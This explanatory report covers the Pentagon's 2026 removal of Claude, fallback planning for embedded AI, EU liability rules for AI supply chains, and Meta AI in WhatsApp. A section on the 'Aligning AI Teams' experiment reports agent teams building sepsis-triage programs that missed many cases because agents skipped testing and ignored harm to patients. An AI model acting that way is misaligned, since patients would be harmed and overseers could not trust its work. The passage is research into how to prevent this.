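A hospital that finds its AI model doesn't work well enough can stop using it only if it can replace the model or manage without it. The US Defense Department had to do one or the other in 2026, when it removed Anthropic's Claude models from its classified systems because of a dispute over contract terms, not a failed test. The removal took about seven months, and staff and contractors described it to reporters while it was under way.

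### The dispute over terms

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to pass the Pentagon's checks for classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Anthropic's partner Palantir, which sells data software to armed forces, hosted Claude inside secure military networks and built it into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Anthropic was therefore the developer, Palantir the integrator and the Defense Department the deployer. Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and officials described adoption as strong.

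Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot than an agent. It sat "on top" of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. It condensed large amounts of data into a form analysts could read. A model in that position is easier to remove than one that controls machinery directly.

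By February 2026 the Pentagon had spent months pressing four AI developers to let the military use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. A senior official told Axios that the department might cut ties with Anthropic, but conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

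The Pentagon objected partly on principle, saying it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the exclusions covered broad areas of use and gave the company no role in operational decisions.

On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, about an hour before the Pentagon's deadline for the company to back down. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it, as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports. He gave the company six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

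### Seven months of removal

The formal designation followed in the first week of March. The six months therefore ended between 27 August and about 5 September, depending on which announcement is taken as the start.

The United States was in a conflict with Iran at the time, and the Pentagon had used Claude to support its operations there. In March, Air Force Times carried a Reuters story in which sources said the Pentagon was still using the model after the blacklisting. One expert took this as "the clearest signal" of how highly the Pentagon valued Claude, but it may equally show that the department had no replacement ready. Amodei said he did not want troops to lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations", and that Anthropic had discussed a "smooth transition" with the Pentagon in case they reached no agreement.

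The department ordered its contractors to assess and report how far they relied on Anthropic, and to start winding that reliance down. Some staff were slow to comply because they were still building automated workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting that the two sides would settle before the deadline. Another official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", but called the change wasteful.

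By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Anthropic's Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 31 August it added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, its portal for unclassified work, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

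On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, told reporters that "about 90%" of the move was complete. He said that all the Maven and other Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A Korean news story, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), says the BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

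Accounts of the last stage differ on how long the delay lasted and whether it has a known cause. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish report, puts the end of use more than a month after the deadline and describes the delay as unexplained. 정 attributes the delay to Claude being in several systems but puts it at about two months, although the end of August and 5 October are only five weeks apart.

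Maven is the most important case because it was the best-known system that used Claude. Michael's statement implies that it was one of the first to switch. But he had an interest in presenting the change as quick and easy, and he did not say whether his 90% figure referred to systems, users, volume of work or something else. A department that had moved its ten largest systems might still have had hundreds of small ones to find. Maven itself could have switched its main model early while some smaller workflows continued to use Claude. Only a record of which model each workflow used, and when, would settle the question.

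On 27 August Judge Rita Lin blocked the wider measures against Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September, in a separate case under a different law, a federal appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

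### Why the swap was the easy part

Although a source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones", everything around the model took longer.

| What has to change | What people expected in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| The model itself | Minutes |
| Prompts and workflows | Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven |
| Security approval | Months, or 12 to 18 months by one estimate |
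| Users' habits | Much longer than the swap |

A workflow is a series of automated tasks, each with instructions written and adjusted until one particular model followed them properly. Maven used many workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Another model may respond differently to the same instructions or format its answer in a way the next step cannot use. If a workflow has ten steps, and each has a 95% chance of working unchanged with the new model, the whole workflow has about a 60% chance of working. An organisation with 200 such workflows would have to test them all to find the roughly 80 that needed repair.

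Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, gave the estimate of 12 to 18 months for how long certification could take when a new system replaces an existing one. Kahn told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". The whole removal actually took about seven months.

One reason may be that xAI already had clearance for classified work and OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. A presidential order also moves paperwork faster than an ordinary request. If the department met its timetable by shortening security reviews, though, some of the speed came from weaker checks. An organisation planning to remove its own embedded AI should not count on finishing in seven months.

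Retraining staff is the least visible burden of replacing a model. People who have used a model for months know which of its answers to check, but that knowledge does not carry over to its successor. Kahn worries about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, in the early months after a change. Staff will be watching for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. The same could happen at the haulage company without anyone there knowing. A recruiter might have learned that the match list undervalues former soldiers, and keep correcting for that after the integrator has installed a model that undervalues a different group.

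By contrast, OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that a central system can stop the model output of a job running on OpenAI's computers within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is far quicker because it does not include replacing the work.

Some Pentagon staff went back to querying large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, so the department had a fallback for those tasks, though a slower one. Programmers who lost access to Claude Code were frustrated, but one senior official said they should not have been relying on a single tool.

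Opinions of the replacements differed. In March an IT contractor called Claude "the best" and said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than both. The models had changed in the meantime, and neither man was neutral. The department could have settled the question by testing the old and new models on the same tasks and publishing the scores, at least for unclassified work.

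Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. That is one person's estimate, and it reflects more than the quality of the model. The official complained that GenAI.mil could not be connected to other software, could not run agents and was not available inside the inbox, so for this official it was still a standalone tool. Those connections would have saved time, but somebody would later have to find and undo them to remove the AI.

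### What the removal says about control

The Pentagon case is strong evidence against the claim that embedding alone makes AI impossible to remove. Anthropic was a full counterparty that stated its terms, refused others and could keep to what it agreed. The Pentagon was able to end the arrangement, and did so during a conflict in which it was using Anthropic's product.

Few other deployers could do the same. The Pentagon could order its contractors to find and report their use of Claude, and they had strong reasons to obey. The haulage company has no such power over the maker of its personnel software. If the maker would neither change the model behind the match list nor let the company turn it off, the company would have to move its payroll and holiday records to a different product, which could cost far more than the match list was worth.

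The Pentagon also had substitutes for Claude. Three large developers wanted the work, and the main delay was integrating their models into the existing systems. If Claude had been the only capable model, the Pentagon would have had to choose between accepting Anthropic's terms and using Excel.

Having time also helped the department, which chose when to begin the removal and kept using Claude while it prepared the alternatives. Customers who lost Anthropic's Fable model in June had no such period. An organisation that can manage a planned removal over seven months might still be unable to cope if its supplier disappeared without warning.

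The Pentagon replaced one company's models with other models, so its dependence on AI did not fall, and its dependence on Maven, the integrator's platform, seems to have grown. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the department's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems by September. To remove Maven, the Pentagon would have to find replacements for all of those systems too.

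The pessimists' argument is about that second kind of dependence. Nobody at the Pentagon was trying to use less AI, and some were pushing to use more. One official told Vincent that staff were not to bring in any work they had not run through AI at least once. The case shows that a powerful customer can change its supplier, but not whether it could still do the work if it decided that no available model was good enough.

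A buyer that changes suppliers to escape a condition can face part of it again with the new supplier. Some of the limits that Anthropic had asked for returned when the Pentagon turned to OpenAI. According to Scientific American, OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added guardrails on surveillance after protests from its own staff and the public.

### Several interchangeable suppliers

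Michael concluded that, whatever the merits of the dispute, the Pentagon should never have been "solely reliant on one model". He was concerned about performance, because the leading developer changes so often that a customer tied to one developer may soon be using an inferior product. An organisation that keeps several models ready for that reason will also find it easier to drop one.

Contracts with several suppliers are not enough to make their models interchangeable. The organisation also has to keep the instructions for each task separate from any one supplier's software, write test cases with known good answers, and regularly run a second model on them. Where security approval is slow, it also needs to get the second model approved in advance.

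This takes a lot of work. Suppose an organisation has 200 workflows, each takes ten hours to test, and the second supplier updates its model four times a year. Testing every workflow after each update would take 8,000 hours a year, more than four people's full-time work. Testing only the 20 workflows it most needs would take 800 hours. In at least those 20, the organisation would also have to do without any feature that only one supplier offers, and such features are often the reason for choosing a supplier.

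Two suppliers can also fail together. Suppose each of two models is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down for less than one hour a year. But if a fifth of each model's downtime comes from a shared cloud host, both are down for about 18 hours. The second supplier still removes most of the downtime, but less than a customer with two separate contracts might expect. Banks face the same problem with their shared suppliers.

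A second supplier is good protection against a dispute with the first or a decline in its product, but much less so against a fault that all current models share, such as a tendency to write fluent summaries that leave things out.

### Plans for leaving

After the order to remove Claude, the Pentagon's contractors had to work out how much they relied on it. An exit plan is an attempt to work this out beforehand. It lists where the AI is used and what depends on it, names a replacement or a manual method for each use, and sets out who can order the change and how long it should take. The contract also has to let the customer take the prompts and records a replacement would need, because the plan is of little use if the supplier keeps them.

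For the haulage company, the useful terms would be modest:

- The integrator can turn the match list off without disturbing payroll.
- It gives notice, say 60 days, before it changes the model.
- It hands over past match figures in a form that other software can read.

None of this would be expensive for the integrator to provide, but a firm hiring for twelve depot jobs may be unable to get it because the integrator sells to thousands of customers on standard terms.

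Removal plans also need to be tested. Saunders knew the Pentagon's procedures, but his upper estimate was more than twice the time the removal took. People who have never tried to remove a system could easily underestimate the time instead. A company could turn off the AI in one department for a week and record everything that stopped working. It would learn more from this than from a long, untested plan.

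The Pentagon's contractors also had to choose between committing to a new supplier and removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. Quick restoration requires storing old prompts and test results and maintaining unused connections. That costs money and leaves more software to secure, so it makes sense only where a return is likely. Contractors who expected a settlement had a reason to pay for it, but as of October it would not have helped them.

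### Manual operation and tested fallback

A backup supplier doesn't help when the network is down or when no model can be trusted with the task. The organisation then needs people or simpler equipment that can do the work. *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*, a column in the trade publication HSToday, proposes redundancy, manual overrides and clear fallback protocols for AI that forecasts demand for utilities and routes traffic for transport networks.

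In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies abroad gave similar advice to operators who put AI into industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps, turbines and production lines. They told operators to keep people responsible for safety, design systems to fail safely, and cover AI failures in their emergency plans. They also warned about the loss of manual skills, which control room staff need to run the equipment themselves after overriding the AI.

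Taking over from embedded AI is hardest in a crisis. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that AI used to monitor or help run physical infrastructure copes with the kinds of uncertainty that statistics can represent, but struggles with cascading failures outside its training assumptions. People would therefore have to take over when conditions were most confusing. The paper proposes limits on what the AI may do alone, with four modes of human oversight matched to how complex and risky a task is and how severe a failure would be. Operators would then not need a full manual fallback for everything, but somebody would still have to judge the severity of a failure in advance. This is hard for cascades because the damage occurs several steps from the original fault.

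In *Load-Bearing*, a paper the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) make a longer case for acting early. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and point out that utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. They think the stakes are higher now. A faulty model at a bank may produce a needless fraud alert, whereas a faulty control system at a utility may cut off power or water. The comparison somewhat understates the harm a faulty bank model can do, but it explains why they want stricter standards for infrastructure than for ordinary office software.

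Pendleton and colleagues also point out a circular dependence. AI is becoming essential to managing the power grid, while the data centres that run the AI need electricity, water and telecommunications. A grid operator might rely on a remote model to plan how it restores power after a blackout. If the blackout also cuts off the data centre or the lines to it, the operator cannot use the model when it most needs it. The operator's fallback has to work without the power, network or supplier whose loss it is meant to cover.

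Some researchers expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer people who could intervene or reverse course, and want safeguards in place before intervening becomes too difficult. Acting early runs into the Collingridge dilemma, since acting is easiest when people know least about the harm. Fallbacks partly avoid this problem. A water company can keep its manual valves and train people to use them without knowing whether its AI will fail because of a bad update, an attack or a contract dispute.

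The main objection to keeping a fallback is its cost. A fallback pays for itself when its yearly cost is less than p × (L − l), where p is the chance of losing the AI in a given year, L is the loss without a fallback and l is the loss with one. Suppose a fallback would cost a water company $60,000 a year in drills and spare staff, and would reduce the loss from losing the AI from $2 million to $200,000. If the chance of losing the AI is 5% a year, the fallback saves an expected $90,000 a year, which is more than it costs. If the chance is 2%, the expected saving is only $36,000, and a company that considers only its own finances will not pay for the fallback.

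Households and businesses without water lose money too. If the fallback would also spare them $2.7 million, the expected saving at 2% rises to $90,000 a year, well above the cost. Most of that saving would go to customers, so the company has no financial reason to count it. This is the best argument for making fallback a legal duty in essential services. But the figures for p are guesses, and a regulator that overstated them could make utilities spend heavily on drills that did little good.

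If the AI runs a plant more safely than people do, each hour of manual practice adds danger, so it may be better to train in a simulator. Some equipment may be too complex to run by hand at full output. A realistic fallback is then a reduced service, such as water at lower pressure or power for hospitals first, and the operator has to decide on those priorities before a failure.

A manual fallback for less critical work takes far fewer resources. If a recruiter needs five minutes for each CV, reading all 400 of the haulage company's CVs by hand would take about 33 hours. A recruiter with ten hours a week available would need more than three weeks, which would be inconvenient but not disastrous. Reading 40 of them in each hiring round to stay in practice would take under three and a half hours.

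## Who is legally answerable along the supply chain

A fallback lets the haulage company keep hiring when the match list fails, but it doesn't help applicants the list has already ranked too low. They need a company that is legally responsible, and several companies contributed to the ranking. In 2023 Cobbe, Veale and Singh described how AI supply chains spread knowledge and control among firms.

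*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* is a later attempt to record who supplies whom. Starting from 36 model developers, it used a language model to extract links among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, such as news articles and press releases. Some links are indirect; for example, ByteDance reached OpenAI's models through a licence with Microsoft's cloud service. In a check of 50 random entries, 45 fully matched their sources, one had a wrong detail, and four had sources that could not be checked.

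The entries are therefore mostly reliable, but many links are missing. Private deals do not appear, and coverage is best close to the large developers. An applicant would want to know which model the personnel software uses, but the software's maker may never have announced it.

Even the companies involved may not know where a risk lies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests that suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and that some do not realise they have created a risk. Other risks come from interactions between components, and appear only once someone uses the product. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. That is fair in principle, but an applicant would have to investigate every company in the chain before knowing whom to blame.

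### One provider for each system

For each high-risk system, the EU's AI Act generally makes one company, the "provider", answerable for the whole system and requires others to help. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. For embedded AI, this is usually the integrator. As Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, the Act also covers providers based outside the EU if they sell there.

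The main duties depend on a company's role:

- The developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, both for regulators and for companies that build on it, and comply with copyright law. The European Commission adds that developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control over the model.
- The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, test it, design it so that people can oversee it, and show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it.
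- The deployer, under Article 26, has to follow the provider's instructions, give oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

The Act has no separate category for hosts, though a host may count as a supplier to the provider.

Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, another company can take over the provider's role by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. In the first case, a contract may allocate the duties differently.

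The original provider then stops being responsible for that particular system, but it must give its successor technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow access for testing. It has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The maker of a general chatbot could therefore avoid them with a sentence in its terms, even if it knows that recruiters use the chatbot to compare candidates.

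### When modifying a model makes a firm its provider

Integrators often train a general model further on their own data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, quoted by PYMNTS, an integrator counts as a provider of the model only if its changes significantly affect how general or capable the model is, or how much systemic risk it poses. The Commission's *General FAQ* measures this by the computing power used for the modification, with a threshold of one third of the amount used to train the original model. A company above the threshold has to document only its own modification.

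Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations. An integrator would become a provider of the model only if modifying it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training takes roughly six calculations per model weight for each token (a word or part of a word). If the model has 100 billion weights and the integrator trains it on a million old job applications of 1,000 tokens each, that takes about 6 × 10²⁰ calculations, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold. Yet the model could easily learn an employer's old prejudices from a million past hiring decisions.

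A modifier may not know how much computing power the developer used, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* also gives fixed figures of a third of 10²³ calculations for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. According to the overview, if a developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider, even without modifying it.

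If a modification falls below the threshold, there may be nobody who has to update the model's documentation. The law firm Orrick infers in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the original developer remains responsible for compliance even though it did not make the change, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. This gap matters less for a hiring tool, because the integrator is answerable for the finished system however little it changed the model. The gap is wider for an ordinary office assistant, which has no provider with that responsibility.

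### The rules applied to the match list

Suppose the haulage company recruits in the EU and the high-risk rules apply in full. The integrator built a tool that uses a general-purpose model to rank applicants. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) treats a nearly identical case as a change of purpose, which makes the company that built the recruiting tool its provider. The haulage company is the deployer, and the model's developer is answerable for the model but not for the ranking.

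Information then has to pass between them as follows:

| Who informs | Whom | About what | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Integrator | The model's abilities and limits | August 2025 |
| Developer and integrator | Each other, by written agreement | The information, access and help the integrator needs to comply | December 2027 |
| Integrator | Haulage company | How to use and oversee the match list, and how accurate it is | December 2027 |
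| Haulage company | Integrator and regulator | Risks and serious incidents | December 2027 |
| Haulage company | Applicants | That a high-risk AI system helps to decide on them | December 2027 |

The written agreement is required even if the developer releases its general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence. Other free and open-source components are exempt. Trade secrets remain protected by law, so the integrator and developer may still argue about how much to reveal.

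The haulage company can become the provider without writing any code. If it offered the match list to other hauliers under its own brand, it would take on the integrator's duties unless its contract with the integrator said otherwise. A company can also become the provider by changing a system it bought. In Schnurr's example, a retailer buys a tool for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs, then starts using it to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that judges videos of candidates. If the tool's original assessment did not anticipate these changes, they probably count as a substantial modification, and the retailer becomes the provider.

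Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it each year on recent applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off on a settings page. The vendor might replace the underlying model. Schnurr points out that the provider decides how broadly to define the original assessment, which affects who has to repeat it later. An integrator could describe the match list so narrowly that customers become providers by making an ordinary adjustment, and only find out afterwards.

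The legal status of the recruiter's original use of a chatbot is also uncertain. Schnurr considers a company that gives all its staff a general assistant, which the personnel department uses to summarise CVs and compare candidates. If that counts as a change of purpose, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr warns that a low threshold for such a change would turn many ordinary employers into providers. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series in which the paper appeared, and suppliers might benefit from a low threshold or lose customers over it. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still drafting guidelines on these questions.

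### What applies in December 2026

Most of the duties that would help a rejected applicant are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on harmful practices, and a duty to promote AI literacy among staff, which the Omnibus has since softened |
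| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

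The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* confirms the August 2025 date, and the law firm Steptoe stresses that the Omnibus did not suspend duties already in force. Article 25 is in the postponed part of the AI Act. The developer must therefore document its model now, but until December 2027 the Act does not require it to reach a written agreement with the integrator, or require the haulage company to tell applicants about the match list.

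A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are later copies of the same system. If the integrator launches its match list in November 2027, it can keep selling that version without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Embedded AI changes often, which should end many exemptions, but the rule also gives suppliers a reason to describe each update as minor.

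The Omnibus also divides enforcement. The AI Office alone supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, and most systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. National authorities supervise most of the rest, including deployers outside the provider's group. If a large developer sold its own match list, the AI Office would supervise the developer and a national authority would supervise the haulage company. The national authority could ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office would have four months to say whether it intended to act.

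### Compensation for defective software

The AI Act mainly sets duties that regulators enforce, while the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), deals with compensation. It covers products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 directive, so courts may have to decide which directive applies to a program first sold in 2024 and largely rebuilt by later updates.

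The directive explicitly counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. The manufacturer of the finished product is liable for a defective component that it integrated or allowed someone else to integrate, and the component's manufacturer can be liable too. A digital service counts as a component if the product could not perform one of its functions without it, so a remote model may qualify.

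This deals with companies that blame each other. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the companies decide between themselves how to split it. If a court awards €300,000 and the integrator is bankrupt, a liable developer owes all of it. Contracts cannot remove the injured person's rights. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by software updates within its control, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

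The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the integrator's design or instructions, although a claimant could still pursue the integrator. The directive does not cover non-commercial open-source software, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for the result.

Claimants usually struggle most with getting evidence, because the companies hold it. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If a company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. Companies may try to rebut these presumptions.

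If a European hospital's records software failed to warn staff that a patient had sepsis, a court assessing the software would take that failure into account, because the software is meant to prevent harm. The patient would still need to prove, or have the court presume, that a warning would have changed the outcome. This would be difficult if the doctors had already suspected sepsis.

The rejected lorry-depot applicant is worse off, because the directive does not cover a lost job or unfair treatment. It compensates only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. The applicant would have to rely on other laws that the directive leaves intact, such as those on discrimination or personal data. The haulage company could not use the directive to recover the cost of bad hires either, because only natural persons can claim under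 it.

### Systems assembled after purchase

The AI Act resembles Thompson's proposal to name an answerable overseer in advance. This approach works best when one company sells a finished system and the customer uses it as sold. But hospitals and other customers often connect systems after buying them.

Schnurr describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic, and the third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The fourth uses the third system's output to manage beds. The first vendor then releases an update of a kind it had declared in advance, which makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients.

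Suppose the update moves eight in every hundred patients from the high-risk to the low-risk group. The alarm system now applies looser limits to those eight, although nobody has changed it or tested it with the new estimates. Each vendor may have complied with the Act. Schnurr concludes that the combined system can become riskier without a substantial modification to any part of it, which leaves the division of responsibility unclear.

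The Product Liability Directive deals with this somewhat better, because a court has to consider the foreseeable effect of other products used with the one in question. But the court does so only after someone has been hurt. Before that, only the hospital can see all four systems, and it would have to retest the whole chain whenever any vendor announced an update.

AI agents can assemble such a chain by themselves. If the haulage company told an agent to fill twelve depot jobs, the agent might find an outside service that scores CVs and use its scores to choose whom to interview. Nobody at the company would have decided to use AI for ranking, and the agent's provider would have no written agreement with the scoring service. Schnurr argues that the rule about changed purposes does not suit a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour. One possible remedy is to hold whoever gives an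 agent a task answerable for the services it calls. This would make responsibility clear, but it would be harsh on a small employer that cannot see what the agent is doing.

The Act's rules on cooperation also help small companies less in other ways. The duty to make a written agreement covers the integrator and its suppliers, but not the haulage company. The duty should help a small integrator get information from a large developer, since the Omnibus made breaches punishable by fines. But it applies to both companies, so an integrator that failed to get the terms it needed might also be in breach. The AI Office may publish model contract terms, which would save small companies legal fees, but a developer would be free to ignore them.

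### A safety lead in a team of AI agents

A group's combined work may go unchecked even when every member wants a safe result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking single AI agents and teams of agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model, and the programmers could not message one another.

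The agents were told to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even a program that treated only 27 of them and discharged everyone else would have averaged $1,445 per patient. Every program therefore had to miss the safety target, the cost target, or both.

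With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, or to repair it if they noticed. Across all the models, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

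That figure may be too high. Another AI model recorded the behaviours from the transcripts, and it had information on how well each program had done. It had to quote evidence, but it might have searched more thoroughly for neglect in the bad runs.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, nor did telling every programmer it was personally responsible for safety. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked well with some models and unevenly with others. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager. The specification seems to have made the agents more cautious without making them test more.

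The same combination was the most reliable on a second task, recommending news articles, but diffused responsibility explained the gap less well. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at three points, though it had the largest on the sepsis task.

The experiment is only a loose guide to how companies behave. The agents all ran on Claude models, shared a goal and a workspace, and had no customers to lose or trade secrets to protect. Companies also face fines and lawsuits, which might make them check more carefully or reveal less to one another. The finding most likely to carry over is that making everyone responsible is a poor substitute for giving one party the job. Hospitals that make four or five bodies accountable for the same model have reason to take that finding seriously.

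The safety lead could also open and change any part of the program, a power that the AI Act does not give a provider. The integrator is answerable for the match list but cannot rewrite the developer's model. It could still name one employee to run the complete list on test applications after every change, including changes its suppliers make, and let them withdraw the list if the results are bad.

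## Who can negotiate or refuse AI built into platforms

The haulage company can ask its integrator for a better match list, but it cannot make the integrator agree. Someone who uses WhatsApp, Microsoft 365 or Google search has even less influence, because they are one of many millions of people on the same standard terms. In 2025 and 2026, competition and consumer authorities challenged such terms in several countries, and some trade unions negotiated with employers over AI at work.

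### Why one person's refusal achieves little

When a company adds an AI assistant to a service people already use, they come across that assistant before its rivals. The French developer Mistral told the Italian Competition Authority (2025) that the service then becomes the default way to reach the AI, as happened earlier with web browsers. To use a rival's assistant, even a better one, people have to hear about it, install it and remember to open it.

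Refusing is harder still when users cannot turn the AI off. When Meta brought its Meta AI assistant to WhatsApp in Europe in March 2025, users could ignore its button but not remove it. By November, Meta had added an "Ask" button to the search bar and an "Ask Meta AI" option to the screen for forwarding messages. Users who don't want the assistant therefore have to keep avoiding it, even when searching for an old message.

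She could leave WhatsApp, but her contacts would still be there. Suppose thirty drivers at the haulage company's depot use a WhatsApp group to swap shifts, and each would move to another app only after twenty of the others had. All thirty might prefer the other app, yet nobody would go first. The Italian authority calls this a coordination problem, which makes leaving hard even though the apps are free. WhatsApp's monthly users in Italy equal at least 80% of the population.

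### Meta AI in WhatsApp

The first complaint, described in the Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025), was that Meta had added its assistant to WhatsApp by default, without any request from users. The authority suspected Meta of abusing a dominant position in messaging. It also thought users might become "locked in", because the assistant's answers would improve as it learned about them.

On 15 October 2025, Meta barred other companies' general-purpose assistants from the interface that businesses use to connect their systems to WhatsApp. The ban applied immediately to new assistants, while those already on WhatsApp had until 15 January 2026. A restaurant could still use AI to take orders, because AI was not its main product. Meta kept the right to decide "in its sole discretion" which companies the ban covered.

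Rivals tried to negotiate with Meta over its terms for WhatsApp. OpenAI offered staff and money after Meta said that supporting ChatGPT on WhatsApp took too many resources. Elcano, the Spanish company behind an assistant called Luzia, asked Meta to exempt some kinds of message. Neither succeeded. An individual user who disliked the terms would probably have done no better than OpenAI, which makes the world's most widely used chatbot.

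Much of the argument was about whether people would follow an assistant to another app. When Elcano tried to move Luzia's WhatsApp users to its own app in 2024, monthly users fell by 50–60%. OpenAI said that almost everyone who used ChatGPT on WhatsApp used it nowhere else, and that very few installed its app when prompted by notifications. Both companies wanted intervention by the authority and had reason to pick their most pessimistic figures, but what users did in a real migration is better evidence than a forecast.

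Meta answered that WhatsApp was only one app on a phone and that people could easily download another chatbot. It also said that rival chatbots strained systems it had not designed for them, and that the ban affected fewer than ten of the roughly 600,000 business accounts using the interface in the EU. But one of those accounts was ChatGPT's, which had at least 500,000 weekly users in Italy alone, so the number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of people affected.

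The authority's own figures suggest that the default had a limited effect on most people. In November 2025, between 500,000 and 1 million Italians used Meta AI on WhatsApp each day, at most about 2% of WhatsApp's monthly users in Italy. Its main rival, ChatGPT, which people had to add as a contact, had between 50,000 and 500,000 daily users on WhatsApp.

The Italian authority and the European Commission both used interim measures, which are temporary orders that a competition authority can issue before deciding whether a company broke the law. To issue one, the authority has to find an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition.

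| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | Meta bans new rival assistants from WhatsApp |
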